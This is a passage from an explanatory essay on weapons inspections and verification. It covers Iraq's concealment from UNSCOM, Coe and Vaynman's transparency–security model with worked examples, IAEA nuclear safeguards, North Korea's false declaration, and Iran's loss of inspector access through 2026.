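The inspectors seem to have deterred new work as well. Iraq ran secret missile projects in 1992 and 1993 but halted them once a permanent monitoring system was in place. It broke the missile limits again only between 1999 and 2002, when the inspectors were gone. This account comes from UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, in which the inspectors were judging their own work. However, senior Iraqis told them in interviews that the system had deterred Iraq.

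### Weapons destroyed without witnesses

Iraq cheated from the beginning. In its first declarations it admitted to 48 operational missiles and hid another 85, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). It declared no biological weapons. Iraqis fired shots to stop one inspection team from photographing trucks and held another team in a car park for four days. In March 1992 Iraq told UNSCOM that it had secretly destroyed the hidden missiles and thousands of chemical munitions the previous summer.

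Iraq's secret destruction of weapons broke the rules even though it removed the weapons, and it left inspectors unable to account for them all. For each kind of weapon, what Iraq had made or bought, less what it had used and destroyed, should have equalled what was left. UNSCOM's *Letter Dated 27 January 1999* (1999), its last major report on disarmament, lists the gaps. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas, and that the gas would have decayed anyway. Inspectors tested a dozen such shells from an old depot and found the mustard 94% to 97% pure. About 500 aerial bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed were too badly broken up to count. In July 1998 Iraqi officials took away a document that an inspector had found. It suggested that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, so thousands more might have survived.

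In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's weapons industries and was a son-in-law of President Saddam Hussein, defected to Jordan. Iraq then led the inspectors to a hoard of documents on Kamel's chicken farm, and admitted to a larger biological programme and more work on the nerve agent VX than it had disclosed. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had misled it for four years, and withdrew some earlier findings that had favoured Iraq. It had suspected a biological weapons programme before the defection, and had told the Council so in December 1994.

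*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how continued denial kept the sanctions on Iraq in place, but so did new disclosures, because each was further proof that Iraq had been lying. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had forbidden weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM reasonably refused, because Iraq controlled the evidence. But Iraq could not produce records it had never made or had since destroyed, and UNMOVIC later warned that asking a country to prove a negative leads to "unending inspections". South Africa and Libya had an easier time because they admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors in. The Spokesman-Review reported that Saddam conceded in captivity that he should have let the UN watch Iraq destroy its weapons.

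### What else the inspectors could see

Iraq's admissions in 1995 led UNSCOM to stop taking declarations as its starting point and begin investigating the people who had been hiding the weapons. In March 1997 a special team inspected 17 sites, most of which belonged to the Special Republican Guard and the intelligence and security services.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, point out that Iraq's Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing forbidden weapons and protecting Saddam. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but an inspector who searched them would also learn how he protected himself. The United States was meanwhile helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Captured tapes record Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime, and almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were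 to sites of this kind.

Saddam had good reason to suspect the inspectors. In March 1996 UNSCOM began sending pictures from its monitoring cameras to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that the American technicians who installed the system were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the stations. The antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which were useful to American military planners but had little to do with forbidden weapons. UNSCOM's leaders knew about a separate operation that listened to Iraqi radio traffic about concealment, but American officials did not tell UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, or his successor, Richard Butler, about the antennas, because they did not want their access to depend on an international body.

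Gellman relied on unnamed officials and on documents about the operation. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny it, though a few weeks earlier a senior official had flatly denied placing American agents on UN teams. Together, this evidence makes the eavesdropping very likely. The evidence that inspections helped people plot against Saddam is weaker. Coe and Vaynman cite reports that the CIA used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters, but Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that American officials denied having worked with UNSCOM to overthrow him. Saddam did not need proof to be afraid, especially after Congress made his removal American policy in the Iraq Liberation Act of 1998.

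Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors in November 1997 and stopped cooperating altogether in October 1998. In December Butler withdrew his staff, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq.

### The intelligence failure of 2002

No UN weapons inspectors worked in Iraq for almost four years. In 2002, as in 1997 and 1999, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. They had little direct evidence, and Coe and Vaynman write that the judgement rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before 1991 and its biological weapons for years after that, so analysts were not surprised to find no sign of current work.

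An analyst who believes a state is very good at concealment can learn almost nothing from failing to catch it, so a mistaken suspicion can persist. Bayes' theorem, applied earlier to clean inspection reports, shows why. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that Iraq has a programme and thinks a search would have a 10% chance of finding it. If the search finds nothing, the analyst's suspicion falls only to 78%. If the analyst had thought the search had a 70% chance of success, suspicion would have fallen to about 55%.

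American analysts came to assume that Iraq deceived inspectors because it had weapons to hide, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). Saddam, also mistakenly, assumed that the Americans must know the truth about his programmes.

In November 2002, under threat of invasion, Iraq admitted a new inspectorate, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which the Council had created in 1999. In less than four months UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. It supervised the destruction of 72 forbidden missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency found no evidence of a nuclear weapons programme. UNMOVIC also made some progress in accounting for Iraq's old weapons. Iraq said it had destroyed 157 bombs built for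 biological agents, and excavations had by then recovered 128 of them. Even so, UNMOVIC told the Council in May 2003 that its long list of unresolved questions was no shorter. The inspectors had left on 18 March, just before the invasion, and the occupying forces found no weapons of mass destruction.

### Coe and Vaynman's model

Coe and Vaynman think that fear of cheating, the reason political scientists often give for the rarity of arms control, is an incomplete explanation because a state can admit enough inspectors to make cheating obvious. They use a formal model of the transparency–security trade-off to explain why states so often refuse to do so.

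In each period, two states bargain over disputed issues. One, the monitor, proposes how to divide the benefits. The other can secretly spend money on arms, with some chance of success each period. A newly armed state can demand better terms, so without a deal it will try to arm. The monitor may respond with war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. All of these waste resources the two could have shared, so there should be room for a deal in which the monitor offers better terms and the other state stays unarmed.

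In a *closed deal*, the monitor relies on its own spies and satellites. The deal can hold if they are good enough to make secret arming not worth the risk. Coe and Vaynman call this condition the *transparency requirement*. If it isn't met, the two states can try an *open deal*, in which the other state admits inspectors or cooperates in some other way. This raises the chance of detection, but the monitor may also learn things that would help it in a war. The *security requirement* is that this advantage be small enough for the monitor to prefer the deal to conflict. Coe and Vaynman prove that if openness gave the monitor no advantage, some level of inspection would make a deal possible however great the temptation to cheat.

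To illustrate the requirements, suppose that the issues in dispute are worth 1 in each period and that each state values a payoff next period at 0.9 of the same payoff now. The benefits over all periods are worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Conflict is worth 7 to the monitor and 2 to the other state, so it destroys 1 of the 10. An attempt to arm reduces the other state's payoff by 0.2 and has a 10% chance of success in each period. Once that state is armed, conflict is worth 8 to it. With these values, the monitor would rather fight at once than wait for the other state to arm.

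Take the closed deal first. The monitor will not accept less than the 7 it could get by fighting, so it can offer the other state at most 3. For that state, complying is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, starting from the next period. If it cheats and the monitor detects failed attempts with probability p, it can expect

−0.2 + 0.9[0.1 × 8 + 0.9(2p + 3(1 − p))] = 2.95 − 0.81p.

Complying is at least as good for the state as trying to arm when p, the monitor's chance of catching it, is at least 0.25/0.81, or about 31% per period. At 31%, a state that kept trying to arm would still have about a one-in-four chance of succeeding before the monitor caught it.

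For other values, the condition in Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 is

δ[λ + p(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(A − U) − k.

Here δ is the discount factor (0.9 in the example), λ is the chance of arming in one period (0.1), S is the surplus that a deal saves (1) and k is the cost of trying to arm (0.2). A is the value of conflict to the other state once it is armed (8), and U is what that state gets if the deal collapses before it arms (2). The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

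Suppose now that spies and satellites cannot reach 31%, so the other state has to let inspectors in. It can still expel them and arm openly. Counted in the same way as before, this would be worth −0.2 + 0.9(0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2) = 2.14 to that state, so its share of the deal must be worth at least 2.14/0.9, or about 2.38. That leaves at most 7.62 for the monitor. If what the inspectors learn makes conflict worth more than 7.62 to the monitor, no division of the benefits will satisfy both states, even if the inspectors detect every violation.

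A smaller military advantage also makes the deal harder to keep. If openness raises the monitor's value for conflict to 7.5 and lowers the other state's to 1.5, the monitor can offer only 2.5, and the chance of detection has to reach 36%. The speed of arming matters even more. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success instead of 10%, the closed deal requires a 97% chance of detection, and the ceiling on the monitor's value for conflict in an open deal falls to 7.02. Iraq was probably closer to this second case, because it had made chemical and biological weapons before and still had the scientists who knew how.

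The size of the trade-off depends on what inspectors must examine and what other secrets are nearby. A factory that makes nuclear material is large and hard to disguise. Turning that material into a bomb takes less space, and the tests can look like work on ordinary explosives, so inspectors might need to visit many military bases. Inspection also gives rivals less new information about an open society, because they can already read about its affairs in the newspapers.

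### Warships, armies and aircraft

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but not their armies or air forces. The Washington and London naval treaties capped these ships' size, guns and total tonnage but did not provide for inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and journalists could follow the work. A French delegate remarked that it was difficult to lay a keel "without the world knowing it", and Britain's Admiralty expected to miss only small violations.

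Soldiers and aircraft were much harder to count. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have handled this. Allied officers had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919, and Britain and France thought this had worked. But Britain refused to accept inspectors itself. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want foreigners to see the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials worried that the Japanese would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

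This contrast is probably Coe and Vaynman's best evidence, because the same governments discussed all these weapons in the same years and limited only the kind they could watch from outside. One part fits the model awkwardly. In the model, a state fears that the monitor will use what it learns to attack or to arm. Britain worried instead that French inspectors would see how weak it was and stop believing its promise to defend France against Germany. Secrecy can therefore protect a state's credibility with its allies as well as its safety from its enemies.

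Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the Cold War. Talks on freezing the number of long-range missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after better satellites had made inspectors unnecessary. The INF talks also failed at first, and Coe and Vaynman attribute their later success to a switch to inspections that exposed fewer secrets.

Coe and Vaynman also calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure is the size of the arms races in which the trade-off appeared at least once, not the share of arming that the trade-off caused. They do not estimate how much spending the states would have avoided without it, but conclude that it may explain a substantial portion of the failures to control arms.

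Case studies can show what officials believed and whether they acted on it. The British cabinet papers and the Iraqi tapes are good evidence of this because the officials were not trying to persuade outsiders. But a few famous cases cannot show how often the trade-off decides the outcome, and Coe and Vaynman did not choose theirs at random from all the rivalries in which states might have limited arms. Officials may also use secrecy as an excuse. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders came to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

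### Other explanations of Iraq's conduct

Saddam gave a different reason for keeping inspectors out. He told George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him in 2004, that Iraq could not afford to look weak to its neighbours, above all Iran, with which it had fought a long war in the 1980s (the records are in Battle 2009, *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI*). On this view, he wanted Iran to suspect that he still had weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman reject the idea, citing Koblentz's finding that no evidence supports it. The interviews are some evidence for it, though Saddam may not be a reliable witness, since he was a prisoner explaining a disastrous decision.

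Saddam also told Piro that the inspectors would have shown the Iranians where to do the most damage, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saddam's Weapons Bluff Aimed at Iran*. This fear fits the transparency–security trade-off, except that the danger comes from a third country and not from the monitor. It differs from a bluff because inspectors could in principle keep a list of targets secret, but they could not certify that Iraq was disarmed without ending Iran's doubts about whether it had weapons.

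Others suggest that Saddam was bluffing his own people. According to press reports collected in *FBI: Saddam Feared Iran More Than U.S. Attack*, he stunned his top commanders three months before the invasion by admitting that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Their surprise shows that the secret was well kept at home, and helps to explain why foreign spies got it wrong. But he may not have deceived them on purpose, since they would also have been surprised if he had only limited what each of them knew about his weapons programmes.

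Braut-Hegghammer adds that the leadership could not fully control its subordinates, which economists call a principal–agent problem. Officials ordered to cooperate have their own reasons to delay, to protect themselves or to hide past mistakes. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish the result from a policy of deceit. If this happened often in Iraq, Saddam did not choose some of the obstruction, and a model that treats Iraq as a single decision-maker will explain it incorrectly.

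Pauly (2025) argues in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, that the main difficulty was that the United States could not convince Iraq it would ever lift the sanctions, however Iraq behaved. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that the monitor can offer a reward for compliance and that both sides know what it is worth. If Iraq expected no reward, it had little reason to accept even inspections that posed no danger to Saddam. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found that Iraq had resisted long-term monitoring until 1993 because it equated the presence of inspectors with continued sanctions.

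These explanations can all be partly true. The trade-off best explains which sites Iraq obstructed, since a bluff aimed at Iran would not require special resistance at palaces and security offices. It explains less well the years before 1995, when Iraq really was hiding weapons programmes and had reason to obstruct inspectors simply to avoid being caught.

Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections, the United States would have been satisfied, and there would have been no war. The last step is the hardest to defend because, as *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) explains, scholars disagree about why the United States invaded. Some think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and terrorism, in which case convincing inspections might have prevented the invasion. Others think it wanted to preserve and extend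 American dominance, in which case no inspection report would have been enough.

The model also leaves out a misunderstanding. Its two states know everything about each other except whether the other has tried to arm, so the monitor would understand that an innocent state might refuse inspections to protect its security. American leaders mostly did not understand this about Iraq. Some intelligence analysts raised the possibility, but senior officials took each refusal as a sign of guilt.

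### Could neutral inspectors have eased the trade-off?

In principle, a third party could search everywhere and report only whether the inspected state was complying, so the monitoring state would learn nothing useful for a war. In the worked example, an inspectorate that kept the monitoring state's value for conflict at 7.2 instead of 8 would make an otherwise impossible deal possible. Coe and Vaynman accept this but warn that the inspected state may fear that spies will join the inspectors.

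UNSCOM was open to infiltration by spies partly because it had little money and depended on governments for staff and equipment. The American technicians who worked on its cameras came with the equipment. To remove this weakness, UNMOVIC's founders hired nearly all its staff on UN contracts, bought most of its equipment themselves and paid for both with a share of Iraq's oil revenue. Governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but were to get none in return. UNMOVIC also planned to give Iraq part of every sample it took and send the rest to at least two laboratories. UNSCOM had shared no samples with Iraq, which then disputed the results.

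Such reforms would have helped most if Saddam's main fear was for his own safety. They could not rule out spying, because an inspector on a UN contract could still report to a government at home, and UNMOVIC still relied on American and other foreign aircraft for some of its photographs. They also could not assure Iraq that the sanctions would end, because only the Security Council could lift them and the United States had a veto.

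UNMOVIC had too little time to show how much its independence mattered. Iraq let it in while American troops were gathering nearby, so its better access may have owed more to the threat of invasion than to trust in the inspectors. When it left, it had spoken to 14 of the 54 Iraqi scientists it had asked to interview in private. Some of those it had not yet reached had taken part in destroying Iraq's anthrax and might have helped to close one of the oldest gaps in the accounts.

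## The International Atomic Energy Agency: detecting diversion of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked beside UNSCOM and UNMOVIC in Iraq, a country that had lost a war. Unlike them, it also inspects civilian nuclear sites across most of the world, usually because governments have agreed to it by treaty. It has caught several of those governments cheating, and one of them, North Korea, went on to build nuclear weapons.

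### A bargain over nuclear technology

Most of these inspections rest on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* describes a two-tier bargain in which the five recognised nuclear powers would work towards disarmament and help the other members with peaceful nuclear technology, and the others would never seek nuclear weapons. Argentina did not join until 1995, and critics there called the bargain "the disarmament of the disarmed".

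The bargain is hard to police because nuclear technology is *dual-use*, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to the 3–5% most power reactors use can also enrich it to the 90% that weapons designers prefer. Reactors also produce plutonium, the other main bomb material, in their fuel.

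Each member without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. The IAEA monitors this material through *safeguards*, a system of accounting, inspection and surveillance. Inspectors cannot stop a government from taking its own uranium, but they try to detect a diversion early enough for other governments to respond, and to deter it by making early detection likely.

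### How much matters, and how soon

The IAEA plans its work around a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into metal bomb components. These estimates, from the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms, assume that the state has already built the necessary workshops and tested its methods.

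| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium in pure compounds | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

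The time available for detection should roughly match these conversion times, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. In practice, the two match only loosely. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, so a well-prepared state that removed some the day after an inspection might finish the metal components before the next one. It would still have to assemble the weapon, a step the conversion times don't include. The agency may also allow more time for detection in countries where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

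### Balancing the books

Inspectors check a plant's records much as an auditor checks a warehouse. Suppose a plant that separates plutonium starts the year with 30 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 195 kg. The books say that 35 kg should be left. The staff then measure everything in the plant and find 32 kg. Accountants call the gap *material unaccounted for*:

30 + 200 − 195 − 32 = 3 kg.

The gap may be innocent, because plutonium sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 1% of the year's receipts, or 2 kg, a plant that has diverted nothing will show a gap of 3 kg or more about one year in fifteen. If inspectors raise the alarm only when the gap exceeds 3.3 kg, they will wrongly accuse such a plant one year in twenty and have a 99% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, one significant quantity.

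Accounting works much less well at large plants. If the plant handles ten times as much plutonium, the standard deviation is 20 kg. The alarm threshold rises to 33 kg, and the chance of noticing a loss of 8 kg falls to about 11%. By the deterrence condition given earlier, an 11% chance deters only a state that would lose at least eight times as much from discovery as it would gain from success. Balancing the books every month would expose a theft of 8 kg taken all at once, because the error on a month's receipts would be under 2 kg. It would probably still miss the theft of two-thirds of a kilogram a month.

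Material in separate containers is easier to check. If 100 drums each hold 2 kg of plutonium, a thief who wants 8 kg has to empty four. Inspectors who test the contents of 16 drums chosen at random have a 51% chance of finding at least one empty drum. For a 90% chance, they have to test 44. The agency's glossary gives 50% as an example of the detection probability that a check on fresh fuel might aim for.

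Seals and cameras save inspectors from remeasuring all the nuclear material at each visit. If a drum's seal is unbroken and the camera has recorded nobody near it, last year's measurement still holds. Inspectors call this *continuity of knowledge*. After a long break in this continuity, they cannot restore it from the old pictures and have to find the material and measure it again.

Environmental samples can expose nuclear work missing from a state's records. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories look for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. A uranium particle's composition can show how highly the material was enriched, even if the rest is long gone.

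### What inspectors missed in Iraq before 1991

Before the Gulf War, inspectors mostly checked declared nuclear material at declared locations. They regularly counted the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, while Iraqi scientists worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site. Iraq was also building an undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya. More accurate accounting would not have exposed this work, because none of it appeared in the accounts.

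Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that the IAEA's board approved as a model in 1997. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with a day's notice, and take environmental samples there. They must give two hours' notice, or sometimes less, to enter another building on a site they are already visiting.

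The protocol is voluntary, so a state can remain in good standing under the NPT without it. A government that refuses it may only want to protect industrial or military secrets, so refusal does not prove cheating.

The agency later extended the same idea by assessing a country's nuclear programme as a whole. It may draw on the state's own data, inspection results, commercial satellite images, records of nuclear trade and smuggling, and intelligence from governments (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). An inspector who notices that a country has bought parts for more centrifuges than it has declared can ask where the rest are.

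### North Korea's false declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under the treaty until 1992. That May it declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant at Yongbyon and sent the cloths to laboratories abroad.

Chemists can tell when plutonium was separated from used reactor fuel by measuring how much of it has decayed. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in 14.35 years. Separation removes any americium already present, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. About 4.7% of the plutonium-241 decays within one year, 9.2% within two and 13.5% within three. North Korea's samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but they would all have had the same age if its declaration had been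 true.

The samples could not show how much plutonium North Korea had made. To estimate that, inspectors wanted to visit two sites they suspected held waste from plutonium production. American satellite pictures suggested that North Korea had tried to disguise the sites. In February 1993 the agency showed the pictures to its board, which called for a special inspection. North Korea refused and in March announced it would leave the NPT. The board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which imposed no sanctions.

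North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Inspectors watched the frozen site for eight years. The deal broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

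*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. This is true of North Korea only because it left the treaty first, keeping plutonium it had made as a member. Inspectors had detected its cheating within months of their first inspection. Enforcement was weaker because China opposed sanctions and an attack on Yongbyon might have started a war that destroyed Seoul. Even so, exposure led to a freeze that probably delayed North Korea's bomb by several years.

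### The disclosure dilemma

The United States took a risk when it showed the IAEA's board its satellite pictures. Such pictures reveal how sharp the cameras are, which can help an adversary hide its next site. American officials faced a similar difficulty over the Russian 9M729 missile.

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to reveal intelligence about other states' violations but hold back because they fear exposing their sources and methods. They argue that international organisations, which political scientists usually praise for spreading information, can solve this problem only if they keep some information secret.

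Suppose a government has a spy inside another country's weapons programme. Exposing the programme would be worth 10 to the government, but it would lose the spy, whom it values at 15, so it stays silent. It could instead tell an international agency where to look. Inspectors could visit the site, take their own samples and report what they found without mentioning the spy. If inspections expose the programme half the time, the tip is worth 5. If the agency has a 20% chance of leaking the source, the expected loss is 3, so the government gains by sharing what it knows. If the chance of a leak is above one in three, it stays silent.

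To test the argument, Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence disclosures and studied all known cases of nuclear proliferation. According to a summary of their results, governments shared more intelligence after the IAEA became better at protecting it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The second finding is harder to attribute to better secrecy alone, because the agency also gained new rights of access and better laboratories in the same period.

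Sharing intelligence with the IAEA has drawbacks. Governments with large intelligence services gain influence over where inspectors look, and the agency, which is supposed to make states more open, has to keep some of its own evidence secret. Inspectors also have to check that a tip is not a forgery or a pretext. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, regards intelligence sharing as risky for both sides but critical to verification.

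A government may also keep quiet to protect the treaty itself. Carnegie and Carson (2015) argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity can weaken a treaty by raising the known rate of cheating. If everyone learns that one state is cheating and getting away with it, others may conclude that cheating is common and start programmes of their own. In an earlier presentation, Carnegie and Carson (2014) said that a government should conceal what it knows if publicity will not make the violator comply and other states are likely to react by cheating too, and otherwise publish it. They proposed to test this on 13 states whose secret weapons programmes American intelligence had discovered.

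### Iran from 2002 to the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile announced that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Under the rules Iran then followed, it did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so the construction alone broke no obligation. But inspectors soon found that Iran had imported uranium and tested centrifuges without declaring either. The IAEA now expects a state to send preliminary information about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one.

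The board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. As the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran did not comply. It kept adding centrifuges. In 2009 Iran admitted to a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, shortly before the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew about it.

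In 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas. That much gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, of which 7.4 kg is uranium-235. Even if Iran had enriched all of it to weapons grade, it would have had less than a third of a significant quantity.

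Under the deal, Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to let inspectors monitor uranium mills and centrifuge workshops as well as enrichment plants. A secret programme would therefore have needed its own uranium, centrifuges and plant, and inspectors might have noticed any of the three. If Iran refused a request to visit a suspicious site, the parties had at most 24 days to settle the dispute.

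In return, the UN suspended its sanctions. If any of the other parties complained to the Security Council, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran could not count on a friendly veto to block the sanctions if it cheated.

The deal did not keep the United States from withdrawing, even though inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost track of how many centrifuges it was making. That April it began to enrich uranium to 60%, which takes nearly all the work needed to reach 90%.

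Iran did much of its uranium enrichment under inspection. In November 2024 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, visited the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which were still under regular inspection, according to the IAEA (2024). Other governments knew roughly how much 60% uranium Iran had and how fast the stock was growing, but they could not agree on what they would give up to stop it. Britain, France and Germany used the complaint procedure in August 2025, and UN sanctions returned the next month, though Russia and China disputed their legality.

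### Two wars and the loss of access

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had not cooperated with a long investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026), and the United States joined in later. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants.

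Iran suspended cooperation with the agency later that month under a law passed by its parliament, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, the IAEA (2025) told its board. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and started a longer war. In June, Grossi expected inspectors to return to the enrichment sites because of an American–Iranian memorandum, according to Pandey's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (2026), but Iran never let them in.

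The agency last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, its most dangerous material. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) dates that estimate to 13 June 2025, the day the first war began. The stockpile would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities and about 36 times the uranium-235 allowed under the 2015 deal. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for seventeen months.

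The agency has also never seen a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there on the morning the bombing began. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In October 2026 Grossi told the Security Council that he had no evidence of repairs at the damaged sites, as PTI's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reported. That is mildly reassuring about the old plants but does little to establish where the uranium is, because the whole stock would fit in a few dozen canisters and satellite images cannot show what is inside a tunnel.

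Iran has given several reasons for keeping inspectors out:

- It told the agency in November 2026 that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).
- Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said in September that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible".
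- It argued that information from inspections could reach the United States, which sits on the agency's board, and help it to plan attacks. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) adds that Iran pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.
- Its atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that there would be no inspections while the agency refused to condemn the attacks, according to Sputnik's *Iran Refuses IAEA Inspections Until Attacks on Nuclear Facilities Are Condemned* (2026).

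The agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but insists that Iran is still legally obliged to grant access. In its November report, it offered to return at short notice and proposed that Iran start with small technical steps, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes. It also said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, which is different from finding that Iran had done so.

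The board met the following week. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical reason now kept inspectors out. Grossi told the board that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. Najafi replied that blaming Iran for the lost inspections reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

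Grossi's assessment undercuts Iran's claim that access is physically impossible, and a condemnation of the attacks would not make inspectors safer or their reports more secret. Iran's fear of leaks is more serious. The location of the uranium would be very valuable to anyone planning another strike, and an inspectorate that reports to a board with American members may struggle to guarantee its secrecy. Iraq faced the same transparency–security trade-off, and Iran's refusal is likewise poor evidence that it means to build a bomb.

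The Security Council is unlikely to force Iran to accept verification. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) explains that Russia and China voted against and can veto new sanctions. The 2015 deal included a way to reimpose sanctions despite a veto, but Britain, France and Germany have already used it. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that month that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The most promising inducement is probably an assurance against further attack, which the IAEA has no power to give.

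### Whether the treaty reduces weapons programmes

Famous failures are a poor guide to the NPT's overall effect, because governments that considered a bomb and decided against it usually go unnoticed. Statistical studies have tried to estimate the effect from the whole record. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of 13 earlier studies found that treaty members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant link.

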